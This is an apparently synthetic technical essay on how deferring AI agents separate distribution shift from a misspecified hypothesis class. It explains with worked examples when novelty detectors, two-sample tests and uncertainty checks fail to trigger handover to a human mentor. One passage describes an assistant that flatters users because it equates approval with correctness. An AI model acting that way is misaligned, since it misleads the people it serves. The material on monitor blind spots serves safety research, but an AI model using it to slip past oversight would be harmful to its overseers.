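# Telling distribution shift from a wrong hypothesis class when an agent's self-checks raise an alarm

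## Four faults that raise similar alarms

Distribution shift and a wrong hypothesis class can both cause a machine-learning model to make bad predictions. Under distribution shift, the data the model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. With a wrong hypothesis class, the learning procedure had no correct model to choose from, so the predictions would be off even if the data never changed. The distinction matters for AI systems that hand a decision to a person when their own predictions look unreliable, because the two faults have many of the same warning signs but mostly need different remedies.

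### Learners, hypothesis classes and mentors

A learner is a procedure that takes examples, each an input X with its outcome Y, and selects a model that predicts Y from X. It selects from a fixed set of candidates called the hypothesis class. For someone who fits a trend with a ruler, the class is the set of straight lines. For a neural network, it is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. For an agent that plans ahead, it may be a collection of world-models, which are candidate accounts of how the environment responds to each action. The learner returns a member of the class whatever the data look like, so many guarantees in learning theory rest on realizability, the assumption that the truth is also a member. Statisticians call the class well-specified when this assumption holds and misspecified when it fails.

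A deferring agent learns, acts, and can pass a decision to a mentor, which is either a human or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that its designers already trust. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines one such agent precisely. The agent holds a set of world-models, each with a probability, and a set of policies that the mentor might be following. At each step, it takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95%, and computes the highest expected reward it can secure in the worst of them. It then draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and computes the reward the mentor would get in that world. The agent defers if the mentor's reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

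Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Both results assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the world-models and the mentor's policy is among the candidate policies. A designer can choose a set of world-models large enough to make the first assumption harmless, but then the calculation may not be computable.

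Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, have the agent decide whether to ask for help by how far the current input is from earlier ones, rather than by its beliefs. They assume that an action the mentor would take at input x′ loses at most L·‖x − x′‖ in payoff at a new input x, where L is a constant. The payoff is the chance of getting through the round without an irreparable mistake. Even with this assumption, they show that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the rate of asking and the shortfall against the mentor both tend to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward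 where errors are irreversible, and again assumes that the policy class is known.

These results explain why a deferring agent checks its own model. It needs to estimate its reliability to decide when to ask its mentor and when to act, because always asking saves the mentor no work and never asking eventually leads it to act on a bad prediction in a way it cannot undo. The proofs that such an estimate suffices depend on realizability. If realizability fails, an alarm may go off for a reason the agent was not designed to handle, or may not go off at all.

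### Three changes between two periods

Write P(X) for how often each input occurs, P(Y) for how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) for the distribution of outcomes at a given input, which is the relation that the model is supposed to learn. P(X|Y) runs the other way and describes the inputs typical of an outcome. The joint distribution factors in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

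P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The common kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. The cartoons are novel inputs, an extreme case in which the new data fall in a region that the training data hardly covered. In milder cases, some familiar inputs only become more common. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list blurred cameras among the causes, along with a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that works in Fahrenheit. The unit mix-up is arguably a different fault. If the input is the recorded number, a recorded 30 now means a much warmer day than before,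 so the relation between the number and the outcome has changed. The kind of shift can therefore depend on what one counts as the input.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate it with medical diagnosis, where an outbreak makes a disease more common without changing the symptoms it causes. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a cough. Then 17% of all patients cough, and 47% of those who cough are sick. If the share of sick patients rises to 30%, 31% of patients cough, and 77% of those who cough are sick. The change in the base rate alone has changed both P(X) and P(Y|X). A monitor that counts coughs will raise an alarm, and so will one that compares predicted with actual rates of disease. *Beyond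 Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar effect with images. When the experimenters removed a class from the test data, tests that used only the inputs detected the change through its indirect effect on the inputs.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), the boundary between local and world news depends on where a newspaper has its offices, so the same article can carry different labels in two cities. Outdated facts are arguably a form of concept shift too. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained before 2023 that, when asked which team Messi plays for, favours Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The question looks familiar, so nothing about the input reveals the error. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift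 as the hardest kind of shift for any learner, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between X and Y, and any remedy has to include further learning.

| Fault | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | usually changes as a result | same | usually changes as a result |
| Label shift | usually changes as a result | changes | usually changes as a result | same |
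| Concept shift | same, in the strict definition | usually changes as a result | changes | usually changes as a result |
| Wrong hypothesis class | can stay the same | can stay the same | can stay the same | can stay the same |

The literature uses these names inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found one definition of covariate shift that requires P(Y|X) to change, the opposite of the usual meaning. They proposed using the term "covariate shift" only where the inputs cause the outcome, as with credit card fraud, and "label shift" (which they call prior probability shift) only where the outcome causes the inputs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* likewise says that whether P(X) or P(Y) counts as having changed depends mostly on the causal direction one assumes.

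Pure cases may also be uncommon. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) because they considered them rarer than pure shifts and, at the time, impossible to solve. But Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) write in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that real data often combine both changes, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that pure covariate shift and pure label shift have been criticized as insufficient for common tasks.

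Each of these shifts is a difference between earlier and later data. If the joint distribution is the same in both, there is no shift, however badly the model predicts.

### A class that never contained the truth

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a class of models with parameter θ as correctly specified if some value θ* generates the data, and misspecified if no value does. This definition involves only one period, so a class can be wrong from the first day and stay wrong even if no distribution in the table changes. More data generally doesn't help. Jewson contrasts misspecification with a badly chosen prior (poor starting beliefs over the members of the class), whose influence fades as observations accumulate. With a wrong class, the learner's beliefs settle on the member closest to the truth, which can still be far from it.

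A wrong hypothesis class is a different fault from a wrong model. After a concept shift, the fitted model is wrong, but the class may well contain the new truth, in which case a learner with enough recent examples can find it. If the class is wrong, no model in it is correct, so the learner can't find one there. Jewson deliberately takes no position on whether a mismatch comes from the data or the model. An outlier may be a faulty measurement, or it may reflect part of the process that the model leaves out.

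Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, carry the definition over to AI agents. Their agent acts in a stationary environment, one in which the process that turns actions into feedback never changes. Call the true distribution of feedback after action a Q(·|a), and the distribution under hypothesis θ Q_θ(·|a). The class is misspecified if, for some action a,

min over θ of D_KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) ) > 0,

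where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero only when they coincide. One of their cases is an assistant whose hypotheses conflate a user's approval with correctness. The assistant gives agreeable answers, the feedback on those answers fits the hypothesis that approval tracks truth, and that hypothesis makes agreeable answers look best. The loop can sustain itself indefinitely without any shift in the data. Xu and colleagues also report matching behaviour in experiments on six families of language models, although behaviour alone cannot settle whether such models carry anything like the hypothesis class in the theory.

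The flexibility of modern networks makes a wrong hypothesis class less of a concern, but doesn't necessarily rule one out. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, accept that very large models bring the misspecified case close to the well-specified one. They add that a class of smooth functions does not contain a true function with a jump, and that such mismatches occur in practice.

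### A straight line fitted to a curve

Gogolashvili and colleagues recall that Shimodaira found in 2000 that covariate shift calls for a correction when the hypothesis class is misspecified, as when the truth is quadratic and the class contains only linear functions. To see how the faults interact, suppose the truth is y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis class is the straight lines.

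With unlimited data, least squares gives a slope of Cov(x, x²)/Var(x) = (1/12)/(1/12) = 1 and an intercept of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the best line is y = x − 1/6. The gap between the curve and the line is x² − x + 1/6, which is 1/6 at either end of the range and −1/12 in the middle. Its mean square is 1/180, or about 0.0056. Noise alone contributes 0.01 to the mean squared error, so the misfit raises the root mean squared error only from 0.10 to about 0.125. Someone who did not know the true noise level could easily miss it. But the class is still wrong, and more data from the same range will not fix that. If the noise is normal and its size is known, the average divergence between the truth and the best line stays at (1/180)/(2 × 0.01), or about 0.28.

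If the inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, the same line's mean squared misfit rises to about 1.34, some 240 times its old value. At x = 2, the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. P(Y|X) has not changed, so this is by definition a covariate shift, and an extreme one, since none of the new inputs fall in the old range. In a concept shift, the relation itself would change. For example, if the inputs stayed between 0 and 1 but the relation became y = x² + 0.5, the misfit would be 1/180 + 1/4, about 0.26.

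| Situation | Inputs | Relation | Mean squared misfit | Average gap, truth minus line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 to 1 | x² | 0.0056 | 0 |
| Inputs move | 1 to 2 | x² | 1.34 | 1.0 |
| Relation changes | 0 to 1 | x² + 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

Outcomes run too high in both of the lower rows, so someone who watches only the errors may well conclude each time that the relation has changed. In the middle row it has not. A learner whose class included the quadratics would have recovered y = x² from the old data and stayed accurate when the inputs moved. The shift led to errors only because the class was wrong. Gogolashvili and colleagues state the general rule for models with a fixed number of parameters. If the class contains the true relation, ordinary fitting finds it wherever the inputs fall. The best member of the class depends on where the inputs fall only if the class is wrong.

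Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let ε be the largest gap between the truth and the nearest member of a finite class F, let C be the largest factor by which any input becomes more frequent, and let n be the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of least squares on the new inputs is at most of the order of

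C ε² + C log(|F|/δ)/n.

The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first does not. Amortila and colleagues also construct cases in which the error of least squares comes arbitrarily close to C ε² even with unlimited data, so the amplification is real and not an artefact of a loose proof. When inputs move from 0–1 to 1–2, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A shift can also increase error within the training range. If inputs concentrate between 0.9 and 1, the line's misfit rises to 0.015, nearly three times the training figure.

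Label shift is hard to separate from covariate shift in this example. Apart from the noise, each outcome between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one input, so making high outcomes more common amounts to making high inputs more common. The two shifts differ when the same input can occur with quite different outcomes, as a cough can occur with different illnesses.

The engineering label "out-of-distribution" has the same ambiguity. Hodge and colleagues consider a traffic sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain the system was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside it, but appeared in too few training images. A third sign may be missing from the model because of the model's structure or training. All three can count as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. More images should help with the rare sign, but they may not help with a gap that comes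 from the model's structure.

### What each fault calls for

Poor performance alone does not show which fault caused it. Cai and colleagues apply a model that predicts employment, trained on West Virginia data, to Maryland, where its accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. Maryland may have more people whose employment was already hard to predict, people of kinds that were rare in West Virginia, or the same kinds of people with different chances of employment. Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting the old data in the first case, surveying the missing groups in the second, and collecting new data or finding better input variables in the third.

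A deferring agent should respond differently to each of the four faults. If the input is novel, the agent should ask the mentor about it and can keep deciding familiar ones alone. If the frequencies of the outcomes have changed, it should correct the base rates; Lipton and colleagues show how to do this without labels from the new period, provided the classifier meets certain conditions. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the old examples are misleading, and the agent should relearn from recent data. If the hypothesis class is wrong, someone has to enlarge it. Until then, the agent should keep deferring wherever the misfit matters, because the mentor's answers cannot lead it to a model outside the class.

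Confusing these faults leads to two kinds of error. The first is over-deference, in which the agent hands over decisions it would have made correctly. Suppose an agent has learned y = x² on inputs between 0 and 1, from a class that includes the quadratics, and its inputs then move to the range from 1 to 2. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs goes off at every one of them, so the agent keeps consulting the mentor even though its predictions are right. The second is missed failure, in which the agent acts alone on a wrong prediction because no alarm led it to defer. If the relation instead changes to x² + 0.5 while the inputs stay between 0 and 1, an agent that relies on the same alarm will make this error. A missed failure can also follow an apparent repair. If an agent limited to straight lines mistakes its misfit between 1 and 2 for a concept shift, it will refit its line to the recent data,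 its errors will become small again, and it will stop deferring until the inputs next move.

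## What tests for unfamiliar inputs detect

Before acting on a prediction, a deferring agent can compare the new input with its training inputs and raise an alarm if they look too different. A novelty detector, which most of the literature calls an out-of-distribution detector, does this for one input at a time, while a two-sample test does it for a whole batch. Both can run from the first day of deployment because they don't require knowing whether the agent's predictions were right.

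### Scoring one input

A novelty detector assigns each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Common designs differ in how they compute the score.

Some detectors measure distance. A neural network classifier computes in layers, and the numbers in its last layer but one, called features, are a compressed description of the input. The detector records the average feature vector μ_c of each class c in the training data, together with the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new input x with features e(x), it computes

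min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Because of Σ⁻¹, a deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training features hardly vary. In the example of the straight line fitted to a curve, the only feature is x itself, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so the score is 12(x − 1/2)². It reaches 3 at the ends of the training range and 12 at x = 1.5. A threshold of 3 therefore accepts every training input and rejects everything outside the range.

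Other detectors use the classifier's confidence. The last layer gives each class a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The simplest confidence score is the highest of these probabilities, and a low score is treated as a sign of novelty. Variants use the largest logit or the spread of the probabilities. These scores take almost no extra computation, but confidence doesn't always fall as inputs become less familiar. Suppose a classifier has learned from inputs between 0 and 1 whether x exceeds 1/2, and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 1/2))). Its confidence is 99.3% at x = 1 and keeps rising with distance from the training range, so x = 2 scores as more familiar than any input the classifier learned from.

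A detector can also estimate the density p(x), which is high where training inputs were common and low where they were rare. This requires a generative model, which models the inputs themselves. If training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the density is 1 inside that range and 0 outside it, so the detector can perfectly identify inputs outside the range. The density of photographs is much harder to estimate and interpret.

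Researchers usually evaluate detectors on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

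### Comparing a batch with the training set

A batch of inputs can be unusual even if no single input is. If the inputs concentrate between 0.9 and 1, the line predicts less accurately than in training, but every input lies inside the training range. The distance score at 0.95 is 2.43, below the threshold. A test can detect the change only by examining the whole batch, because a hundred consecutive inputs from the top tenth of the range would almost never occur under the training distribution.

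A two-sample test looks for differences of this kind. One widely used statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel κ(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If x and x′ are independent draws from the training distribution P, and z and z′ are independent draws from the new distribution Q, then

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(z, z′)] − 2 E[κ(x, z)].

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is the similarity between groups. With the simple kernel κ(x, x′) = x·x′, a move from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2 gives 0.25 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 1, which is the squared difference between the two means. This kernel cannot detect a change that does not alter the mean. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) instead uses sums of Gaussian kernels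 with several widths, which make the discrepancy zero only if the two distributions coincide.

A discrepancy estimated from finite samples varies by chance, so the tester needs to know how large it gets when nothing has changed. The tester can draw many batches of the same size from the reference distribution, compute the discrepancy for each, and take the 95th percentile as the critical value. A new batch raises an alarm if its discrepancy exceeds that value, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

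### Faults that inputs cannot reveal

The alarm rate of any test that uses only inputs depends only on P(X). Concept shift, strictly defined, leaves P(X) unchanged, so the test's alarm rate after the shift equals its false alarm rate before it, however large the shift and however many inputs the tester collects. Detectors that use a classifier's features or confidence have the same limit, because after training these are also functions of the input.

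The same reasoning applies to a wrong hypothesis class on familiar inputs. The straight line is off by 1/6 at x = 0 and x = 1, which are both ordinary training inputs. An input-only test has no access to the correct outcomes there, and a distance or density computed on raw inputs is the same whether the learner chose from lines or quadratics.

| Situation | Single-input detector | Two-sample test | Predictions |
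|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic learner, inputs move to 1–2 | alarm | alarm | right |
| Linear learner, inputs move to 1–2 | alarm | alarm | badly wrong |
| Linear learner, inputs concentrate in 0.9–1 | no alarm | alarm | worse than in training |
| Either learner, relation becomes x² + 0.5 | no alarm | no alarm | wrong |
| Linear learner, nothing changes | no alarm | no alarm | wrong near 0, 1/2 and 1 |

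The top two rows matter most for diagnosis because their alarms are identical, yet only one of the two learners can carry on alone. Label shift adds another ambiguity. In an outbreak, a two-sample test on symptoms will detect the extra coughs, although each coughing patient looks ordinary to a single-input detector. Real changes often combine several shifts, so an alarm about inputs may coincide with a concept shift that did not cause it.

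### What the detectors measure instead

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that popular detectors do not measure unfamiliarity correctly, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Distance methods measure whether an input's features lie far from the training features. Confidence methods measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its known labels to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

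The mismatch comes from the way classifiers learn. Training favours features that separate the known classes, and a feature that would identify an unfamiliar input may be useless for that. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The task had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' features were almost the same as the cats'. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

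Li and colleagues tested how much of this error a better distance measure could remove in four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel images by their features, using novel examples that a real detector would not have. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method, but strictly it is a limit on linear separation, and a more flexible detector might do somewhat better. Irrelevant features were a second source of error. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions also required novel examples, and directions that helped detect one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

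Confidence methods can flag familiar inputs as novel and accept novel ones as familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier should have low confidence in any one label, even though the photographs are familiar. Confidence scores separated these images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. By contrast, a small network that had learned to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence. Across 14 larger models and three sets of novel images, the highest-probability score accepted an average of 66.5% of novel images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. One of the three sets, ImageNet-OOD, shares no classes with the training data, so every image accepted from it is also a wrong prediction. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from a dataset built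 on image captions. This is less worrying, because the task is the same and the model may well have answered many of them correctly.

Density estimates have a different flaw. A detector needs the ratio of two densities, p(x | novel)/p(x), and the training data determine only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Suppose the detector scores each input by its density under a normal distribution with mean μ. The correct model has μ = 0, but it also counts inputs far below zero as novel, and its AUROC is about 0.86. The AUROC rises to its maximum of about 0.92 as μ goes to minus infinity, which is absurd as a model of the data. The density also depends on how one records the input. If inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1 are stored as their squares, small values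 become much denser than large ones, so the same data point can look more or less typical.

When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features fit the familiar images worse, it got steadily better at detecting novel ones. A modern image-generating model did reasonably well at recognizing pictures of plants and animals as novel, but failed badly on pictures of textures.

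Several of the obvious fixes create new problems. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. It improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that were merely corrupted or came from another source. An agent trained this way would ask for help more often on inputs it could otherwise have handled. Adding an explicit "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar images in testing resembled those in training. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", identified bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues object to ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty on similar grounds.

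Scaling helped more but did not remove the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest model tested still had more than 5% error that Li and colleagues classed as irreducible, and even the best available detector's error was well above that limit. Some of the apparent gains arose because detection on this benchmark jumped for models whose pre-training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "novel" images came. The 5% figure is for a model released in 2023 and could be lower for a current one. But the underlying argument applies to models of any size, because even a very large network's training may not require the feature that would distinguish the next unfamiliar input.

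### Unfamiliar inputs and inputs outside the model's scope

Even a detector that recognized unfamiliar inputs perfectly would not tell an agent what it most needs to know, which is whether its prediction is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made this distinction explicit. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

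D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An input is out of distribution relative to a training set, but it is out of scope relative to a particular model. Replacing the model can change the second without changing the first.

The straight line shows how familiarity and scope can differ. Suppose a prediction counts as correct if it lies within 0.1 of the curve. The line then succeeds for x between about 0.07 and 0.93 and fails everywhere else, so about 14% of the training range is familiar but out of scope. For a learner that has found the quadratic, every input is in scope, including the unfamiliar ones between 1 and 2.

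Guérin and colleagues measured the mismatch between unfamiliar inputs and network errors on real images. They tested 54 scenarios, combining three image datasets, nine kinds of unfamiliar input for each dataset, and two network designs. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios, because the network had also misclassified familiar images. It missed a larger share when images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered to fool the network, and it also rejected many correct predictions on those images. For instance, one network was 94% accurate on the original images and still 80% accurate after a moderate increase in brightness.

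The 7% depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on familiar images and wrong on all novel ones. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector misses 500 of the network's 10,500 errors, or about 5%. With only 1,000 novel images, it misses 500 of 1,500, or a third. So if an agent rarely meets novel inputs, a larger share of its errors should occur on familiar ones.

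The choice of goal also affected which detector looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors that were current in 2022, and the ranking for finding unfamiliar images differed from the ranking for finding errors. One detector raised an alarm whenever an image's features fell outside a box drawn around the training features. It caught slightly more errors after the researchers removed misclassified training images before drawing the box. Its average recall, the share of errors caught, rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Removing those images makes sense because a training image the model gets wrong is out of scope even though it is familiar, so it should not help define what is safe.

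A model's scope is known only once the true answers are, so a monitor that runs before then has to use a substitute. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose one for aircraft in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network locates the corners of a runway in a camera image. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for monitoring of a system's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, and Valentin and colleagues address the last of these. Unlike Guérin, they define an input as out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its predictions rely on.

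Valentin and colleagues use a network that divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch by a vector of 384 numbers. They express every vector as a combination of at most eight of 512 fixed directions, which they call atoms. The training images came from two simulators and two satellite sources. Atoms that were active about equally often in all four count as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, while the others count as style, such as the colour palette of one source. Content atoms carried about 82% of the weight in the final prediction step. The monitor checks which atoms are present in the parts of the image that drive the prediction. It treats the image as out of scope by default, and each relevant atom it finds can only raise its estimate that the prediction has support.

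Using 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. The test was easy, however, because the out-of-scope images were crops with all four runway corners cut away. The result shows that the monitor can tell whether a runway is in view, but not that it catches bad predictions on images that contain one. Such predictions do occur. The average error was 4.4 pixels against a median of 1.9, and errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Relying on content also does not guarantee accuracy. A network trained from scratch placed 80% of its weight on content atoms, about the same share, but its average error was 7.4 pixels. The monitor does have a practical advantage over a distance score, because it can identify which feature was missing. But it depends only on the image, so it cannot detect a concept shift.

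### When the hypothesis class is a simulator

In simulation-based inference, unlike in the cases above, an unfamiliar input can be evidence that the hypothesis class is wrong. A scientist writes a simulator, a program that takes parameters θ and random noise and produces artificial data. A neural network trained on many pairs of parameters and simulated data learns to infer a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters, from data. The hypothesis class is the simulator with all its permitted parameter values, so real data unlike anything the simulator produces are evidence that no member of the class describes the world.

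This is consistent with the argument about concept shift, because the input to such a network is a whole set of observations, including the outcomes of the process under study. If the simulator generates straight lines with noise, each input is a scatter of points (x, y). A test on these inputs can detect curvature because they include y.

A gap between simulation and reality can also cause errors in the inference itself. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for this kind of inference, contrasts trained networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard sampling method for Bayesian models. If the sampler converges, it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. A trained network may return something else when the data lie far from the simulations it was trained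 on, and its stated uncertainty then no longer has a clear meaning.

Schmitt and colleagues build the maximum mean discrepancy into a test for such gaps. Comparing raw data would be impractical, so they compare summaries:

1. A summary network compresses each dataset into a fixed number of values, while a second network infers the parameters from those values. Training adds a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard normal distribution.
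2. After training, the tester simulates fresh datasets and computes their summaries.
3. The tester passes the real datasets through the same summary network and estimates the discrepancy between the two sets of summaries.
4. To obtain a critical value, the tester repeats the comparison many times with simulated batches as large as the real one. A discrepancy above the 95th percentile raises an alarm.

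In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues used a model that predicts reaction times from how people accumulate evidence before making a choice. They replaced 10% of the simulated responses with very fast guesses, as an inattentive person might produce. The discrepancy rose from 0.45 to 2.68, and the difference between the network's posterior and the one from Markov chain Monte Carlo rose from 0.25 to 2.66. Very slow responses raised both less, to 1.18 and 0.55. In these cases the discrepancy tracked the failure that Kühmichel and colleagues describe, in which the network stops computing what it was built to compute. In another experiment, on a model of tumour tissue, the test separated data with 75% of cells affected by necrosis from ordinary simulations essentially every time.

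Tests for unfamiliar inputs can miss a faulty model when data are scarce. Schmitt and colleagues took a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, generated time series from versions with one component missing, and tested whether the full model's summaries exposed the faulty versions. With five series, the test detected virtually all of them. With one series, it detected the version without a compartment for carriers only 63% of the time. They then tested Germany's actual case counts, found no alarm, and concluded that the model was well specified for that period. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because the case counts formed a single time series, and a test that misses one known fault more than a third of the time cannot rule out others.

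The test can also miss errors that the summaries discard. In the simplest experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, a network estimated the two coordinates of a mean from 100 points, for which two summary values are enough. When they changed the spread of the points, or replaced some of them with noise from another distribution, the two summaries looked normal and the discrepancy did not rise. With four summaries, the test detected the same errors, but the network estimated the means less accurately on the faulty data, while the network with two summaries was largely unaffected. Discarding information about an error can therefore protect the estimate from it, but also leaves the user unaware of the error.

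A test for unfamiliar inputs can miss a wrong hypothesis class in the straight-line example too. Suppose a simulator draws an intercept and a slope from standard normal distributions and generates 100 points with noise of 0.1, with x between 0 and 1. If the real data follow the curve x² with the same noise, the fitted slope is about 1 and the intercept about −1/6. Both values are ordinary for this simulator, so a test on these two summaries raises no alarm. A third summary, the standard deviation of the points around the fitted line, would be about 0.125 instead of 0.100. For 100 points, that is about 3.5 standard errors too high, which is enough to raise an alarm.

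These tests can also raise an alarm when the hypothesis class is correct. Suppose the real relation is a straight line with a slope of 4. The simulator can generate this slope but almost never does, so the data look novel although the hypothesis class contains the truth. Under Jewson's definition the class is correctly specified. Schmitt and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, which compares reality with everything the simulator tends to produce, including its assumptions about which parameters are likely. This is reasonable because a network learns little about parameters that rarely appear in its training data. When they trained a network on a narrow range of handwriting styles and tested it on more extreme styles from the same generator, the discrepancy rose from 0.02 to 1.59 and the error in the inferred style nearly quadrupled. The output was unreliable, but the remedy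 is to simulate a wider range of parameters and retrain, which will not be enough if the simulator itself is wrong. Widening the range can therefore help to tell the two cases apart. A line with slope 4 will stop looking unusual, but the scatter around a line fitted to the curve will not.

The last kind of error produces data within the simulator's normal range. If a faulty instrument adds 0.5 to every outcome, data from a line still follow a line, with a different intercept, so no summary of a single dataset can expose the fault. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, note that one observation carries little information about the gap between simulation and reality, and that many observations carry more, even when their true parameters are unknown. Across 100 datasets, an average intercept of 0.5 would be about five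 standard errors from the simulator's average of 0. But the same average would result if the instrument were sound and the real intercepts were higher than expected. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone does not determine whether the posterior can be meaningfully corrected. Their method fits an explicit model of the error to the unlabelled observations, and it depends on the user choosing a form of error that can explain the gap.

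## What the agent's own uncertainty detects

A deferring agent can also ask for help when it is unsure of its prediction, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. Like a novelty detector, this check can run before the outcome arrives, but it also uses what the agent has learned about how inputs relate to outcomes. The check is limited because the agent can be unsure only about which of its existing hypotheses to believe.

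### Disagreement inside the class

A prediction can be uncertain because outcomes vary even under the right hypothesis (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent does not know which hypothesis is right (epistemic uncertainty). To estimate both, an agent needs many hypotheses rather than one fitted model. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis θ in its class a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability that θ assigns to the observed data, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation, usually a handful of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

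In both cases, the variance of the predicted outcome has two parts:

Var(y | x) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ]).

The first part is the aleatoric estimate, the average noise variance the hypotheses predict. The second part is the epistemic estimate, the variance of their mean predictions. If two equally probable hypotheses predict means of 1 and 3, each with a noise variance of 0.25, the aleatoric estimate is 0.25 and the epistemic estimate is 1.

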